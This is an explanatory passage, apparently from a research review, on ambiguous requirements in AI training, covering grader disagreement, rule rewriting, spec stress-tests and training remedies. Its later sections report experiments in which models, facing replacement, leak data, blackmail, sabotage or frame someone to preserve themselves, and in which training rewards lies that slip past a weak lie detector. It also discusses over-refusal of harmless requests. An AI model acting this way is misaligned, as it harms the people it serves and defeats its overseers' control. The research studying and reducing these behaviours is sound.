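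A likely explanation is that most replies, such as a recipe, have no reason to recognise a right to anything. Someone who reads the rule literally will say that the recipe breaks it, while someone who reads it more loosely will say that the recipe complies because it doesn't deny anyone's rights. Each reader can apply their interpretation with perfect consistency.

He and colleagues also tested how models interpret rules when given no method for doing so. They compared a narrow method, which sticks to the ordinary meaning of the words, with a broad one, which follows the rule's purpose. Where the two gave opposite verdicts, they checked which one matched the model's answer when it was given no method. All five models leaned towards broad readings on average, but not for every rule. Answers almost always matched the broad reading of "minimize existential risks for humanity", while most models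 gave narrow readings of a rule against offending non-Western cultural traditions. A developer who doesn't specify a method therefore gets a reading that depends on the model and the rule.

### Prescribing a method of interpretation

One remedy is to keep the rule's wording and tell every judge how to read it. Courts have conventions for this, and He and colleagues adapted their 12 methods mostly from a legal handbook by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. One method is to treat anything a list leaves out as deliberately excluded. Another is to assume that every word adds something to the meaning.

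They gave each method in turn to all five models, using 5,000 conversations and the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. The average entropies were:

| The response must | No method | Best of the 12 | Worst of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
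| make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| be cautious and conservative | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Almost any method was better than none, but no single method worked best for every rule. Treating omissions as deliberate reduced disagreement the most for the rules about equality and human control, and the least for the rule about assumptions. A developer would have to test methods separately for each rule, and a lot of disagreement would still remain. An average of 0.40 is about what a panel would produce if it split 3–2 on four conversations out of ten and agreed on the others.

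### Rewriting the rule

The other remedy is to reword the rules. He and colleagues chose the five rules on which a different panel, made up of one Qwen model applying each of the 12 methods, disagreed most. A smaller model then proposed new wordings. In one version of the experiment, the researchers prompted it for candidates over several rounds and kept the one with the lowest entropy. In the other, they trained it with GRPO, using a reward based 80% on agreement among readings and 20% on closeness to the original text.

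The best revisions reduced disagreement on 5,000 new conversations to almost nothing:

| Subject of the rule | Main change in wording | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | "discourage and oppose" became "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family and property | "respect" became "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and religion | "respect" became "not contain any content that violates" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
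| Threats to humanity | "minimize" became "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks to humanity | "minimize" became "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three revisions turn a duty into a prohibition. A recipe doesn't discourage or oppose torture, so readers could disagree about whether it met the old rule. It clearly meets the new one, because it doesn't promote torture. Much of the improvement may therefore come from requiring less of ordinary replies. That could be a sensible correction if the developer never wanted recipes to include objections to torture. But if the developer wanted the model to speak up when a user defends torture, the new rule no longer requires it. Seven people rated whether each revision kept the original meaning, from −1 for a significant change to 1 for mostly preserved. A majority accepted the torture revision,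 but its average rating was only 0.43.

Prompting without training produced worse revisions, and a majority of annotators accepted the new meaning for only one rule in five. One revision changed the rule about long-term risks to require at least one "original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme" in every response.

This absurd result shows a weakness in using agreement as a target. Hardly any reply contains a song, so every reader will agree that nearly every reply breaks the rule, and the entropy will be close to zero. The entropy will also be close to zero for a rule that every reply satisfies. The reward for staying close to the original text helps somewhat, but it depends on how many characters change. Adding "not" changes very few, so someone who knows what the rule is for has to read the new version.

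The before-and-after figures also come from the one-model panel, so they don't show whether different models would agree about the new wordings. That kind of panel found the equality rule the clearest of all 56, even though five different models disagreed about it.

### Stress-testing a whole specification

A full specification contains many principles, and a developer can't easily guess which combinations will cause problems. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for problems in scenarios where models trained on the same specification behave differently. They reasoned that these models should behave alike where the specification is clear.

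Researchers took pairs of values from a list of 3,307 that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that made the two values conflict. One request asked for a thrilling story, with no moral lesson, about 14-year-old shoplifters. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had over 300,000 requests. Twelve models from four companies answered them, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. For each request, the disagreement score was the larger of the two values' standard deviations across the twelve models. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

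To connect this to a specification, Zhang and colleagues used five OpenAI models and the company's Model Spec. Three models from different companies judged by majority vote whether each answer complied. The researchers then counted the scenarios in which all five answers failed, meaning the majority found each one either non-compliant or impossible to classify clearly.

This happened in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and 5.1% of scenarios on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, about five times as often. It happened in 9.7% of scenarios with the highest level of disagreement and 0.7% of those with the lowest, a more than 13-fold difference. The argument is that if five models try different answers and none is acceptable, the specification may not allow an acceptable answer.

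This is plausible, but the scenarios with strong disagreement may also be harder. The share of scenarios in which at least one model failed also rose with strong disagreement, from 24% to 82%. Harder questions make every model more likely to fail, so they would produce more universal failures even under a perfect specification. The examples the researchers examined do reveal real problems, but many of these are conflicts, such as one between assuming that users have good intentions and withholding risky information. This is to be expected, because the scenarios were built to set values against each other. A developer would have to search differently to find a word with an unstated frame.

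The judges' own disagreements are closer to that. Across 5,000 answers, pairs of judges gave the same verdict between 68% and 77% of the time, or 72% on average. Since the judges found fault with about 40% of answers overall, two judges answering at random at that rate would agree 52% of the time. Fleiss's kappa measures how far a panel gets from chance towards perfect agreement:

$$\kappa=\frac{0.72-0.52}{1-0.52}\approx0.42.$$

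In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. The OpenAI judge, o3, passed it because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude Sonnet 4 failed it for leaving out well-established science. The spec's principle of factual accuracy could cover only what a reply says or also what it omits, and the judges disagreed about which. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and found that most came from different interpretations, not from mistakes.

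In a blog post with the same title, Zhang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the scenarios are artificial and that they mainly used Claude models to score the answers. They also say that differences between models can come from their training data or other parts of training. So when models disagree on a scenario, the specification is worth rereading, but it may not be at fault.

### Comparing programs written from one description

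Ambiguity is easier to detect in software requirements, because any program written from them has to implement one specific interpretation. Someone can run two such programs on the same input and check whether the outputs match.

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system built on this idea. The system generates test inputs, asks a language model for several programs that meet the same requirement, and runs them all. If the outputs differ, it treats the requirement as ambiguous and asks the user a question. For instance, "Write a function to sort a list of elements" doesn't specify ascending or descending order. In a trial with ten people, the system raised the share of problems GPT-4 solved at the first attempt from 71% to 81%.

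Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025) went further in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* with SpecFix, which rewrites the description without asking anyone. It samples 20 programs, groups those that behave identically and calculates the entropy of the groups. It then picks the largest group that reproduces the examples in the description, and has a model reword the description to favour that group. If no group reproduces the examples, SpecFix first repairs a program until it does.

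One description asked for a function to "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". Ninety per cent of the programs swapped the case of consonants only. The other 10% did both operations in sequence, as the example required, so choosing the majority reading would have been wrong. Adding the word "Additionally" to the description was enough to resolve the ambiguity.

SpecFix changed about 24% of descriptions across two standard benchmarks. These changes raised the share of programs that passed all tests by a third for those descriptions and by 4.3 percentage points overall. In a separate test with one model, agreement among programs helped much less without some evidence of what the author wanted. Reducing disagreement alone added 0.9%, matching the examples alone added 4.2%, and doing both added 6.8%.

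This method also works on software that people have built independently. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) describes tests of suspected gaps in the standards that network equipment follows. Existing implementations behaved differently from one another in sixty groups of cases, which covered all six protocols in the study. For example, after the same message, one program closed a single session while another disconnected the device entirely, though both followed the same standard.

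### When everyone makes the same assumption

Agreement among readers doesn't show that a requirement is clear. If five judges all take "right" to mean the viewer's right, they will vote 5–0 on the bench caption, and both measures will be zero. This is a realistic risk because most of the vision-language models that Lee and colleagues tested defaulted to the camera's viewpoint.

The same problem occurs with programs. In one case from Jia and colleagues, the task was to remove "repeating" connections between points in a network. This could mean deleting every connection that appears more than once, or keeping the first copy of each and deleting the rest. All 20 programs kept the first copy, although an example in the task description showed that this was wrong.

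Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, gave three models standard programming tasks and versions rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. On one benchmark, the models consistently followed a single wrong interpretation in about 10% of the original tasks and over 50% of some rewritten ones, and checking whether programs behave differently would miss all of these cases.

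Sampling more programs will eventually reveal a reading that the model produces occasionally, but not one that it never produces. If 10 programs behave identically, one can be 95% confident that any other behaviour has a probability below about 26%. With 20 programs, the limit falls to about 14% ($1-0.05^{1/20}$).

Human panels can miss a minority reading too. If 15% of graders use the bench's frame, a random panel of five will include none of them 44% of the time ($0.85^5$). Giving the same five people more cases won't help, but recruiting 20 people reduces the chance to 4%. Who is recruited also matters, as the difference between the two dialects on Croker Island showed.

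Comparing programs from different models is a better way to find ambiguous requirements than comparing several from one model. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, cites measurements on ambiguous tasks in which two programs from the same model differed on 28% of inputs, while two from different models differed on 57%. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) reports that ambiguity increases disagreement both within and between models, and recommends clarifying the requirement when programs diverge.

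In Mitsui's own method, a model lists the questions that the requirement leaves open, rather than waiting for readers to disagree. For each question, it writes two programs intended to differ only on that question, then looks for an input on which they give different results. A person chooses the result they want, and the developer keeps the input and the chosen result as a test. The method found an input that separated the two readings for 92.5% of 40 tasks with a known open question. The final test captured the intended choice for 85% of the tasks with one model and 90% with the other. By comparison, 43% of 600 ordinary test sets that models wrote from the same descriptions contained no test that could tell the two readings apart.

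The same approach would work for the bench. A developer could write down the question "whose right?" and create a photograph on which the two answers conflict, instead of asking five judges about the caption and hoping that one of them takes "right" to mean the bench's right. Someone still has to think of the question. Models can produce long lists of candidates, but when Mitsui asked for possible ambiguities in a requirement, only 17% of the points raised concerned the planted one. *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (Hammad and Nojiri, 2026) describes a tool for physicists that keeps the list manageable by flagging at most three risky phrases before any code is written. It offers two readings and rewrites of each phrase.

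### When judges disagree for other reasons

A panel can also disagree about an unambiguous requirement because some of its members can't do the task. The models that Lee and colleagues tested struggled to judge directions from an object's perspective, so a panel of them would disagree a great deal about "on the bench's own right", which has only one reading. Richter and Papadakis point out that some researchers treat disagreement among programs as a sign of ambiguity, while others treat it as a sign that the model has made a mistake.

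One safeguard is to include cases that have the same known answer under every reasonable frame. If the judges disagree about those, their disagreement on other cases is weak evidence of ambiguity. Another check is to plant ambiguities and see whether the judges find them. The 419 programming tasks in *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) could be used for this, because annotators deleted a small piece of necessary information from each. Reading the judges' reasons can also help distinguish ambiguity from label error.

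*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, treats an unstated requirement as obvious if at least half of the tested models meet it. Otherwise, it treats the requirement as ambiguous and the prompt as inadequate. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but most models may skip even a clear requirement.

Finally, a correlation of 0.48 is too low for simulated raters to replace the human panel, especially for users whose views models represent badly, but high enough for them to reduce the panel's work. A developer could run simulated raters on thousands of cases, then show people only the few dozen that cause the most disagreement, along with a random sample of the rest to catch assumptions that the simulated raters share.

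### The case for leaving some rules open

A low ambiguity score isn't always desirable. Lawmakers often choose a broad standard such as "reasonable care" over a precise rule because they can't foresee every situation in which it will apply. A developer who tries to list every kind of harm has the same difficulty. He et al. accept this argument, and Dong et al. add that open wording lets officials adapt to the circumstances of each case.

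A second argument is that ambiguity helps people compromise by letting them agree on a goal and postpone the details. Dong and colleagues tested this on four online public consultations in Taiwan and Austria. More ambiguous proposals didn't attract more support from both main opinion groups. In a British experiment on political statements written by AI, people were less likely to agree strongly with more ambiguous statements and more likely to agree slightly or stay neutral, but about as likely to disagree. These are correlations, measured with simulated raters, and negotiations between politicians may work differently. The results don't address the first argument, which is more important for a developer.

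But flexibility in law depends on institutions. Judges explain their decisions, later courts follow or overturn them, and legislatures can amend a statute that isn't working. According to He and colleagues, training on written principles has nothing comparable, which makes open wording riskier there. They illustrate this with Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift during a deadly epidemic and that a couple wanted to go to the lobby. With no court to correct its reading of "harm", GPT-4 kept the doors shut for the couple's safety, and was still doing so after 16 simulated hours, when one passenger was crying.

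American courts are less tolerant of vague wording when a law imposes punishment, and they can strike down a criminal statute if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. A developer could similarly keep "avoid harm" as a general aim, which people interpret and revise as new cases come up, but require a panel to agree on any narrower rule before using it to penalise an output.

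## Training options once a requirement is known to be ambiguous

Suppose a panel of graders has split over "the plant is to the right of the bench", and the developer has read their verdicts and traced the split to two viewpoints. Rewriting the requirement won't correct the labels graders have already given, and a word such as "polite" stays ambiguous in almost any sentence. The developer therefore still has to decide whether and how to use the contested cases in training.

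### Leaving contested cases out

One option is to keep contested cases from influencing training. A developer who trains on labelled examples can delete the contested ones. In GRPO, giving every answer to a contested question the same reward has the same effect, because all the advantages are then zero.

Researchers who train simulated robots from human preferences already do something similar. An annotator watches two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one, or skips the pair if the two are too alike to compare. In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the skipped pairs to train an encoder that places behaviours far apart if people can easily tell which is better, then used the encoder to choose new pairs for annotators to compare. Their method had the best average result of six preference-based methods on all nine control tasks at one skipping threshold and on eight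 at another. In a drawer-opening task, it succeeded 83.5% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the best alternative.

These pairs were ambiguous only in that the two behaviours were hard to tell apart. Little is at stake in such a pair, so skipping it is sensible. But graders on each side find it easy to choose between the captions "left of the bench" and "right of the bench", so a method that looks for easy comparisons could keep this pair and the graders' disagreement over it.

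Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, give less weight to ambiguous words instead of dropping whole pairs. They count a word as ambiguous if it, or a word with a similar meaning, appears in both the chosen and the rejected reply, since training then pushes its probability up in one and down in the other. Their method beat ordinary direct preference optimisation by up to 8.9 points on one test of chatbot replies and 15.0 on another. With the two bench captions, however, it would give less weight to everything they share, so training would depend more on the disputed words, "left" and "right". If the model represents those two words almost identically, as some text encoders do, the method might give them less weight as well. Neau's reduced penalty for phrases that are probably true is closer to what a developer needs here, though it deliberately excludes directional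 opposites.

Excluding contested examples can remove a lot of data. Very few of the true left/right captions that Liu and colleagues examined were true in both frames. Some of the others probably describe objects without a front and so wouldn't be contested, but dropping every contested caption might still remove much of what the dataset contains about left and right.

Excluding contested cases also leaves the model's existing habits in place. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspect that this happens on a larger scale in safety training, with a model falling back on what it learned in pretraining when the later data don't cover a situation. A vision-language model that already answers from the camera's viewpoint will probably go on doing so if it is never trained on contested photographs. Exclusion therefore suits near-ties, borderline cases of vague words,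 and contested cases so rare that the developer doesn't mind what the model does with them.

### Stating the frame in the input

A developer who knows which frame a grader used can keep the example and add the frame to the input. The bench photograph then produces four training examples that don't contradict each other:

| Caption | Label |
|---|---|
| From the camera's position, the plant is to the left of the bench | true |
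| From the camera's position, the plant is to the right of the bench | false |
| For someone sitting on the bench, the plant is to the left | false |
| For someone sitting on the bench, the plant is to the right | true |

The label is still $P(x,f)$, but the model now receives the frame $f$ as well as $x$, so the classifier's average loss in the earlier illustration can fall from 0.42 to zero. In reinforcement learning, the prompt would specify a description from the bench's side and the grader would apply the same frame, so "right" would earn the higher reward every time.

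The same approach works for non-spatial differences. If each input in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data included the question its graders were answering, a reward model could learn separate standards for helpfulness and harmlessness instead of a blend. For the instruction "don't change the formatting", the developer would add "in this file, for this task".

A developer can state the frame in the prompt only if they know it, and old labels rarely record it. Goyal and colleagues' method of moving the camera and asking again can recover the frame for spatial words, but not for politeness. The grader also has to be able to apply the frame. The AI judges that Wang and colleagues tested were poor at judging from an object's viewpoint, so a developer might state the bench's side correctly in every prompt and still train on poor verdicts. For the bench photograph, a program given the direction the bench faces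 would be more reliable.

Most users won't say whose viewpoint they mean by "left", so the training data need some examples that don't name one, labelled according to a default the developer has chosen. If every example names a viewpoint, the model gets no guidance about what "left" should mean when none is given.

Stating the frame is the best option for ambiguities that a short phrase can settle, such as whose left, which audience or which files. It helps less with a word like "fair", because people may disagree about which standard is right.

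### Training on the spread of verdicts

When nobody knows which frame the graders used, the developer can at least train the model on how they split. If four out of five graders call a caption true, the majority label is 1, but a soft label is 0.8. A classifier trained on the soft label with cross-entropy learns to give "true" a probability of 0.8.

Ordinary true-or-false labels from randomly chosen graders have the same average effect as soft labels, but with more noise. Each label pushes the classifier's score, before the model converts it to a probability, in proportion to the difference between that probability and the label. At a probability of 0.8, each "true" label pushes the score up by 0.2 and each "false" label pushes it down by 0.8, so four "true" labels and one "false" label cancel out. A soft label of 0.8 doesn't push the score at that point. Soft labels therefore help most when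 each case would otherwise have only one label, which a large network might memorise.

If the reward for an answer is the share of graders who accept it, reinforcement learning still pushes the model towards always giving the majority answer. But this soft reward is the same for differently worded descriptions that all put the plant on the left, so GRPO no longer rewards or penalises their wording by accident.

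The developer has to pay for several verdicts per case, and the result doesn't record why people disagreed. This option suits taste and tone, where the developer may want to know how opinion splits. A writing assistant could use it to warn that one reader in five would find an email rude. It works badly for "left", because a person who asks for the plant on the left has one side in mind, so a split verdict doesn't help them.

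### Treating contested pairs as ties

Tie training comes from research on a related problem. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) study features, such as length, that predict which output graders prefer without making it better. They prove that, for a simplified model with fixed features, preference training makes the model rely on such features even with unlimited data and no labelling mistakes.

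Their remedy is to add pairs of outputs that are equally good but differ in other ways. The developer labels each pair at random, or includes it twice with a different winner each time. If $m$ is the gap between the model's scores for the two outputs, the average loss over both labels is

$$-\tfrac12\left[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\right].$$

When two outputs are labelled as equally good, the loss is 0.69 if their scores are equal and 1.13 if they differ by 2. Training therefore brings the scores together, whichever output is ahead, until they are equal. If one of two equally good replies is longer, the model can close the gap only by giving less weight to length, or to whatever else separates them, so the developer doesn't need to know which feature is responsible.

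In the main language-model experiment, a small Llama model chose between two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the better one, but irrelevant details such as the street number almost always pointed to the same hotel in training. When Moya and colleagues reversed that correlation in a test, a model trained without ties was right 64% of the time. Adding ties between hotels whose irrelevant details differed strongly raised this to 87%, and adding ties between hotels whose irrelevant details differed little raised it to 77%. Accuracy on data like the training data stayed at 92%.

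*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, examines which ties are worth including. It shows that a tie has no effect if the model already scores both outputs equally. Its least resource-intensive method trains a model on the ordinary preferences, then picks the ties whose two outputs that model scores most differently. With 500 ties chosen this way, accuracy on a reversed hotel test was 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 chosen at random. In a second task, the safer of two replies usually contained more emojis in training but fewer in the test. Accuracy there was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. The paper assumes a supply of ties and does not settle how to make reliable ones from natural data.

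None of these experiments involves a disputed reading, so the case for using ties on contested readings rests on argument alone. The bench example shows how this might go wrong. The developer would include "left of the bench" and "right of the bench" as a pair twice, once with each as the winner. If 85% of graders prefer "left", ordinary preference training settles at a gap of $\log(0.85/0.15)\approx1.73$. The tie moves the gap to zero, which discards the information that most people meant the viewer's left.

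In direct preference optimisation, an output's score depends on how much more likely it has become than in the starting model. Equal scores therefore preserve the starting odds between the two readings rather than making them equally likely. A model that began by favouring the viewer's-left reading by 99 to 1 would still do so. Training towards equal scores would only stop other training data from moving those odds.

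A more serious risk is that the model learns from many such ties that left and right don't matter. It needs that distinction when someone names a viewpoint, and without it the model may also get worse at photographs of a ball, where there is no dispute about which side the bench is on. A careful developer would use ties only for prompts that don't specify a frame of reference, and include firm preferences for prompts that do.

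Ties fit better where either output would do. In the comparison of replies about gold and silver necklaces, one was much longer than the other, and nobody had specified a length. If their advice is equally good, marking them as equal teaches the model not to treat length as quality. But a contested case isn't automatically a tie, because a user who meant the bench's left still prefers one of the two pictures.

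### Asking, or giving both readings

A model can also resolve the ambiguity by asking a clarifying question, such as "Whose right do you mean?" ClarifyGPT prompts an existing model to do this for programming tasks. Training a model to ask is harder, because a grader who compares single replies sees a question next to a finished answer, and the question hasn't helped the user yet.

In the earlier calculation, asking scored higher than guessing only if the penalty for wrong answers was large enough. Another way to reward asking is to let the conversation continue and grade the answer that follows. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and asking subtracts $c$ for the user's time and annoyance. A model that asks and then answers correctly scores $1-c$. If 85% of users mean the viewer's side, a model that guesses that side scores 0.70 on average, so asking is better when $c$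 is below 0.30. If 98% mean it, guessing scores 0.96 on average, and asking is better only when $c$ is below 0.04.

This reward encourages questions where users mean different things and discourages them elsewhere. But it works only if the users in training also differ in what they mean. If a language model plays the user and always means the camera's left, the question never changes the answer, and training will teach the model being trained not to ask.

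The model could instead give both readings: "The plant is on the left of the picture, which is the bench's own right." Every careful grader should accept this, whichever viewpoint they take, so it gets a higher average reward than "left" alone. It is also more useful than the evasive "beside the bench". However, it makes the answer longer, and a coding agent can't do the equivalent when it must either edit the second file or leave it alone. It is better to ask before taking a large or irreversible action.

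Some rewards discourage this kind of openness. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a system that trains a model to write long image captions. An AI judge compares each caption with a reference caption, checks every difference against the image and records the errors. The reward $R$ depends on how many errors there are and how serious they are. Afterwards, the system applies a further penalty for hedging:

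$$R\leftarrow R\cdot e^{-0.1\max(0,\;n_{\text{amb}}-n_{\text{free}})}$$

Here $n_{\text{amb}}$ is the number of phrases such as "possibly", "could be" and "hard to tell", and $n_{\text{free}}$ is the number allowed without penalty, which is one for every 90 words. A 180-word caption with five such phrases is three over the limit and keeps 74% of its reward.

The paper penalises hedging because a model could otherwise avoid explicit errors by being vague. This is a real problem, since "The awning might be red or orange" is hard to mark wrong even when the awning is plainly red. In the same experiments, rewards based on a single overall score led to shorter captions with fewer false claims but more missing facts, so the model had already learned to avoid errors by leaving facts out. Removing the hedging penalty roughly doubled the rate of hedging phrases, from 0.89 to 1.75 per hundred words.

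The judge's instructions make an exception for genuinely ambiguous images, but the later penalty doesn't, because it counts phrases regardless of what the image shows. According to *ClaimDiff-RL*, the penalty is meant to apply to "a man or a woman" even when both are equally plausible. A model that honestly reports an unclear image can therefore lose reward once it has used up its allowance. The paper doesn't report how many of the hedges that disappeared were honest.

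A developer could keep most of the protection by counting a hedge only when the judge has found that the image settles the point. The caption's wording also matters, because "It could be on the left or the right" contains a phrase on the list, while "on the viewer's left and the bench's right" expresses no doubt. The second wording is better anyway, since the plant's position is certain.

### Judging something easier to see

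Sometimes the best option is to stop training a model to make the ambiguous judgement. OpenAI did this in its safety training. Its earlier models learned to judge whether a request was harmful, then either comply fully or refuse. But the same request can come from a curious student or a criminal, and the wording often doesn't show which.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example with two requests for the same calculations about igniting a pyrotechnic material. OpenAI's o3 answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the other, which was worded slightly more suspiciously. The new method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the model's output instead. The main question is whether the answer would make harm materially easier. One grader gives the answer a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1, another gives it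 a helpfulness score $h$, and the reward is

$$r=h\cdot s.$$

A detailed answer with $h=0.9$ and $s=0$ earns nothing. An answer that withholds the dangerous details but suggests a safe alternative might have $h=0.6$ and $s=1$, and would earn 0.6. A bare refusal is safe but scores badly on helpfulness, so it earns less than the safe alternative.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on two models that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They also compared GPT-5 with o3, which differ in many other ways. In both cases, people who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy rated the answers to up to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

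| | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled test: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled test: output-based training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 (output-based training) | 90% | 56% |

Helpfulness improves a lot and safety a little, and the controlled test is the better evidence for both gains. According to automatic graders, the safety gains in that test came mainly from requests with unclear intent, where the old question was hardest to answer. Safety fell slightly on clearly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less serious. Among unsafe answers to prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

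The user's intent was a missing fact rather than a missing frame, since the user either meant harm or didn't. Judging the output instead helps because the grader can see it. Some ambiguity remains because OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of how thieves steal cars but not detailed instructions, and graders can disagree about where an overview becomes too detailed. Intent also still matters, because the model should refuse a user who openly says they want to blow up a building.

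*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes output-centred training as a growing line of research, but its own method keeps the boundary between answering and refusing and makes the refusals more constructive.

The equivalent for the bench would be to ask whether the plant is in the left half of the picture. Every grader would agree on the answer, and a program could check it. But this is a different requirement, and it doesn't serve anyone who wanted the plant on the bench's left. OpenAI's change has a similar drawback, since a professional who runs firework displays no longer gets the numbers o3 would have given. Replacing the question works best when the old one was only a stand-in for something the developer can judge directly, as guessed intent was for harm.

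### Explaining what was meant

All these options change what the model learns from contested cases. A developer can also try to influence how the model interprets those cases by first training it on an explanation of the requirement. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with an experiment about cheese.

The training conversations expressed preferences such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. These could reflect a taste for affordable things, a taste for American things, or just opinions about cheese. Li and colleagues wrote two specifications, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by pro-America values. They generated documents discussing each specification and trained a copy of Llama 3.1-8B on each set. They then trained both copies identically on the cheese conversations.

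The two models generalised differently. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the intended values less strongly, so both stages contributed.

Of these experiments, this one is closest to the problem of an unstated frame, because the same examples fitted two rules and something outside the examples determined which rule the model learned. For the bench, a developer could write documents explaining that the captions are for people looking at a screen, so "left" means the viewer's left. Nobody has tested this. The method works equally well for either explanation, so a developer who misunderstands the requirement will teach the model that misunderstanding.

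Li and colleagues went on to a more serious test, in which a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking data. The specification explained why self-preservation can distort judgement. All the example conversations were ordinary chats, quite unlike the test. The table gives the share of cases in which the model misbehaved:

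| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

The advantage shrank with more data. On Qwen3-32B, training on many examples with written reasoning eventually did about as well as the combination, with both so near zero that they could no longer be distinguished on this test.

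Kutasov and colleagues found a similar pattern at Anthropic. They started with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of cases on three tests involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%.

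A much smaller dataset, in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, did as well, even though it didn't resemble the tests. Most of its effect came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

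Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why the documents work, ran most of the experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and can't rule out bad behaviour that their tests miss. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewards cheating. An early explanation of an ambiguous requirement may therefore lose its effect if the model is then penalised for a long time based on a different reading.

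In both studies, everyone involved thought that blackmail was wrong, and the difficulty was getting the model to apply that judgement in a new setting. The evidence supports explaining the purpose of a requirement when the examples are correct but fit more than one rule. It gives less reason to expect that an explanation can undo contradictory labels, because neither study is about graders who disagree.

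Recontextualisation is an easier way to supply the missing intention. The model first writes answers under a prompt that discourages a bad habit, such as one telling it to be honest. Training then pairs those answers with a different prompt, one that is neutral or even encourages the habit. In one test, the reward favoured lies that a weak lie detector had missed. Recontextualisation led to fewer lies and better answers than ordinary training, though its developers later found that part of the benefit came from a side effect of how GRPO limits updates. When the lie detector was strong, recontextualisation did worse than ordinary training.

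In the bench example, the developer could have the model write descriptions under the instruction "use the viewer's left and right", then train it on those descriptions paired with a prompt that doesn't mention a viewpoint. This might establish a default without anyone labelling a photograph. But pairing the same descriptions with "use the bench's left and right" would teach the model to ignore the user's instructions, and weaker instruction-following is a known risk of the method. The developer also has to suspect what the reward gets wrong before choosing the prompts.

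### Reasons or firm rules

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both revised their specifications to rely more on explanation. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) replaced a list of separate principles with an account of why Claude should behave in certain ways, though it kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI kept firm boundaries but reorganised its guidance around five values and dropped much of the detail about style, arguing that capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

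The argument for explaining the reason behind a requirement is that no list covers every case. If a coding agent knows that "change only this file" is meant to keep the review short, it can work out that it should probably mention a one-word typo in a second file before fixing it. The rule alone doesn't help the agent when it can't fix the bug without changing a second file.

The argument for firm, unexplained rules is that they are easier to check. A program can compare the list of changed files with the one the user named and get the same result every time. Checking whether the agent respected a rule's purpose requires a judge, and judges bring their own assumptions. A model that reasons about a rule's purpose can also use that reasoning to justify breaking the rule.

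Li and colleagues' results don't support that last worry. They compared a specification containing five rules with two longer versions, one that explained the rules and one that split them into more detailed subrules. Both longer versions reduced misbehaviour. With the bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B twisted its own safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. This fell to 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the rate was 6% with the bare rules, 2% with the subrules and 0% with the explanations.

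All three versions in the experiment contained the same five rules, so it doesn't show that reasons can replace rules. A developer can use both in training. The documents can explain the purpose of "change only this file", while the penalty applies only to what a program can check, such as an edit to a file the user explicitly told the agent to leave alone.
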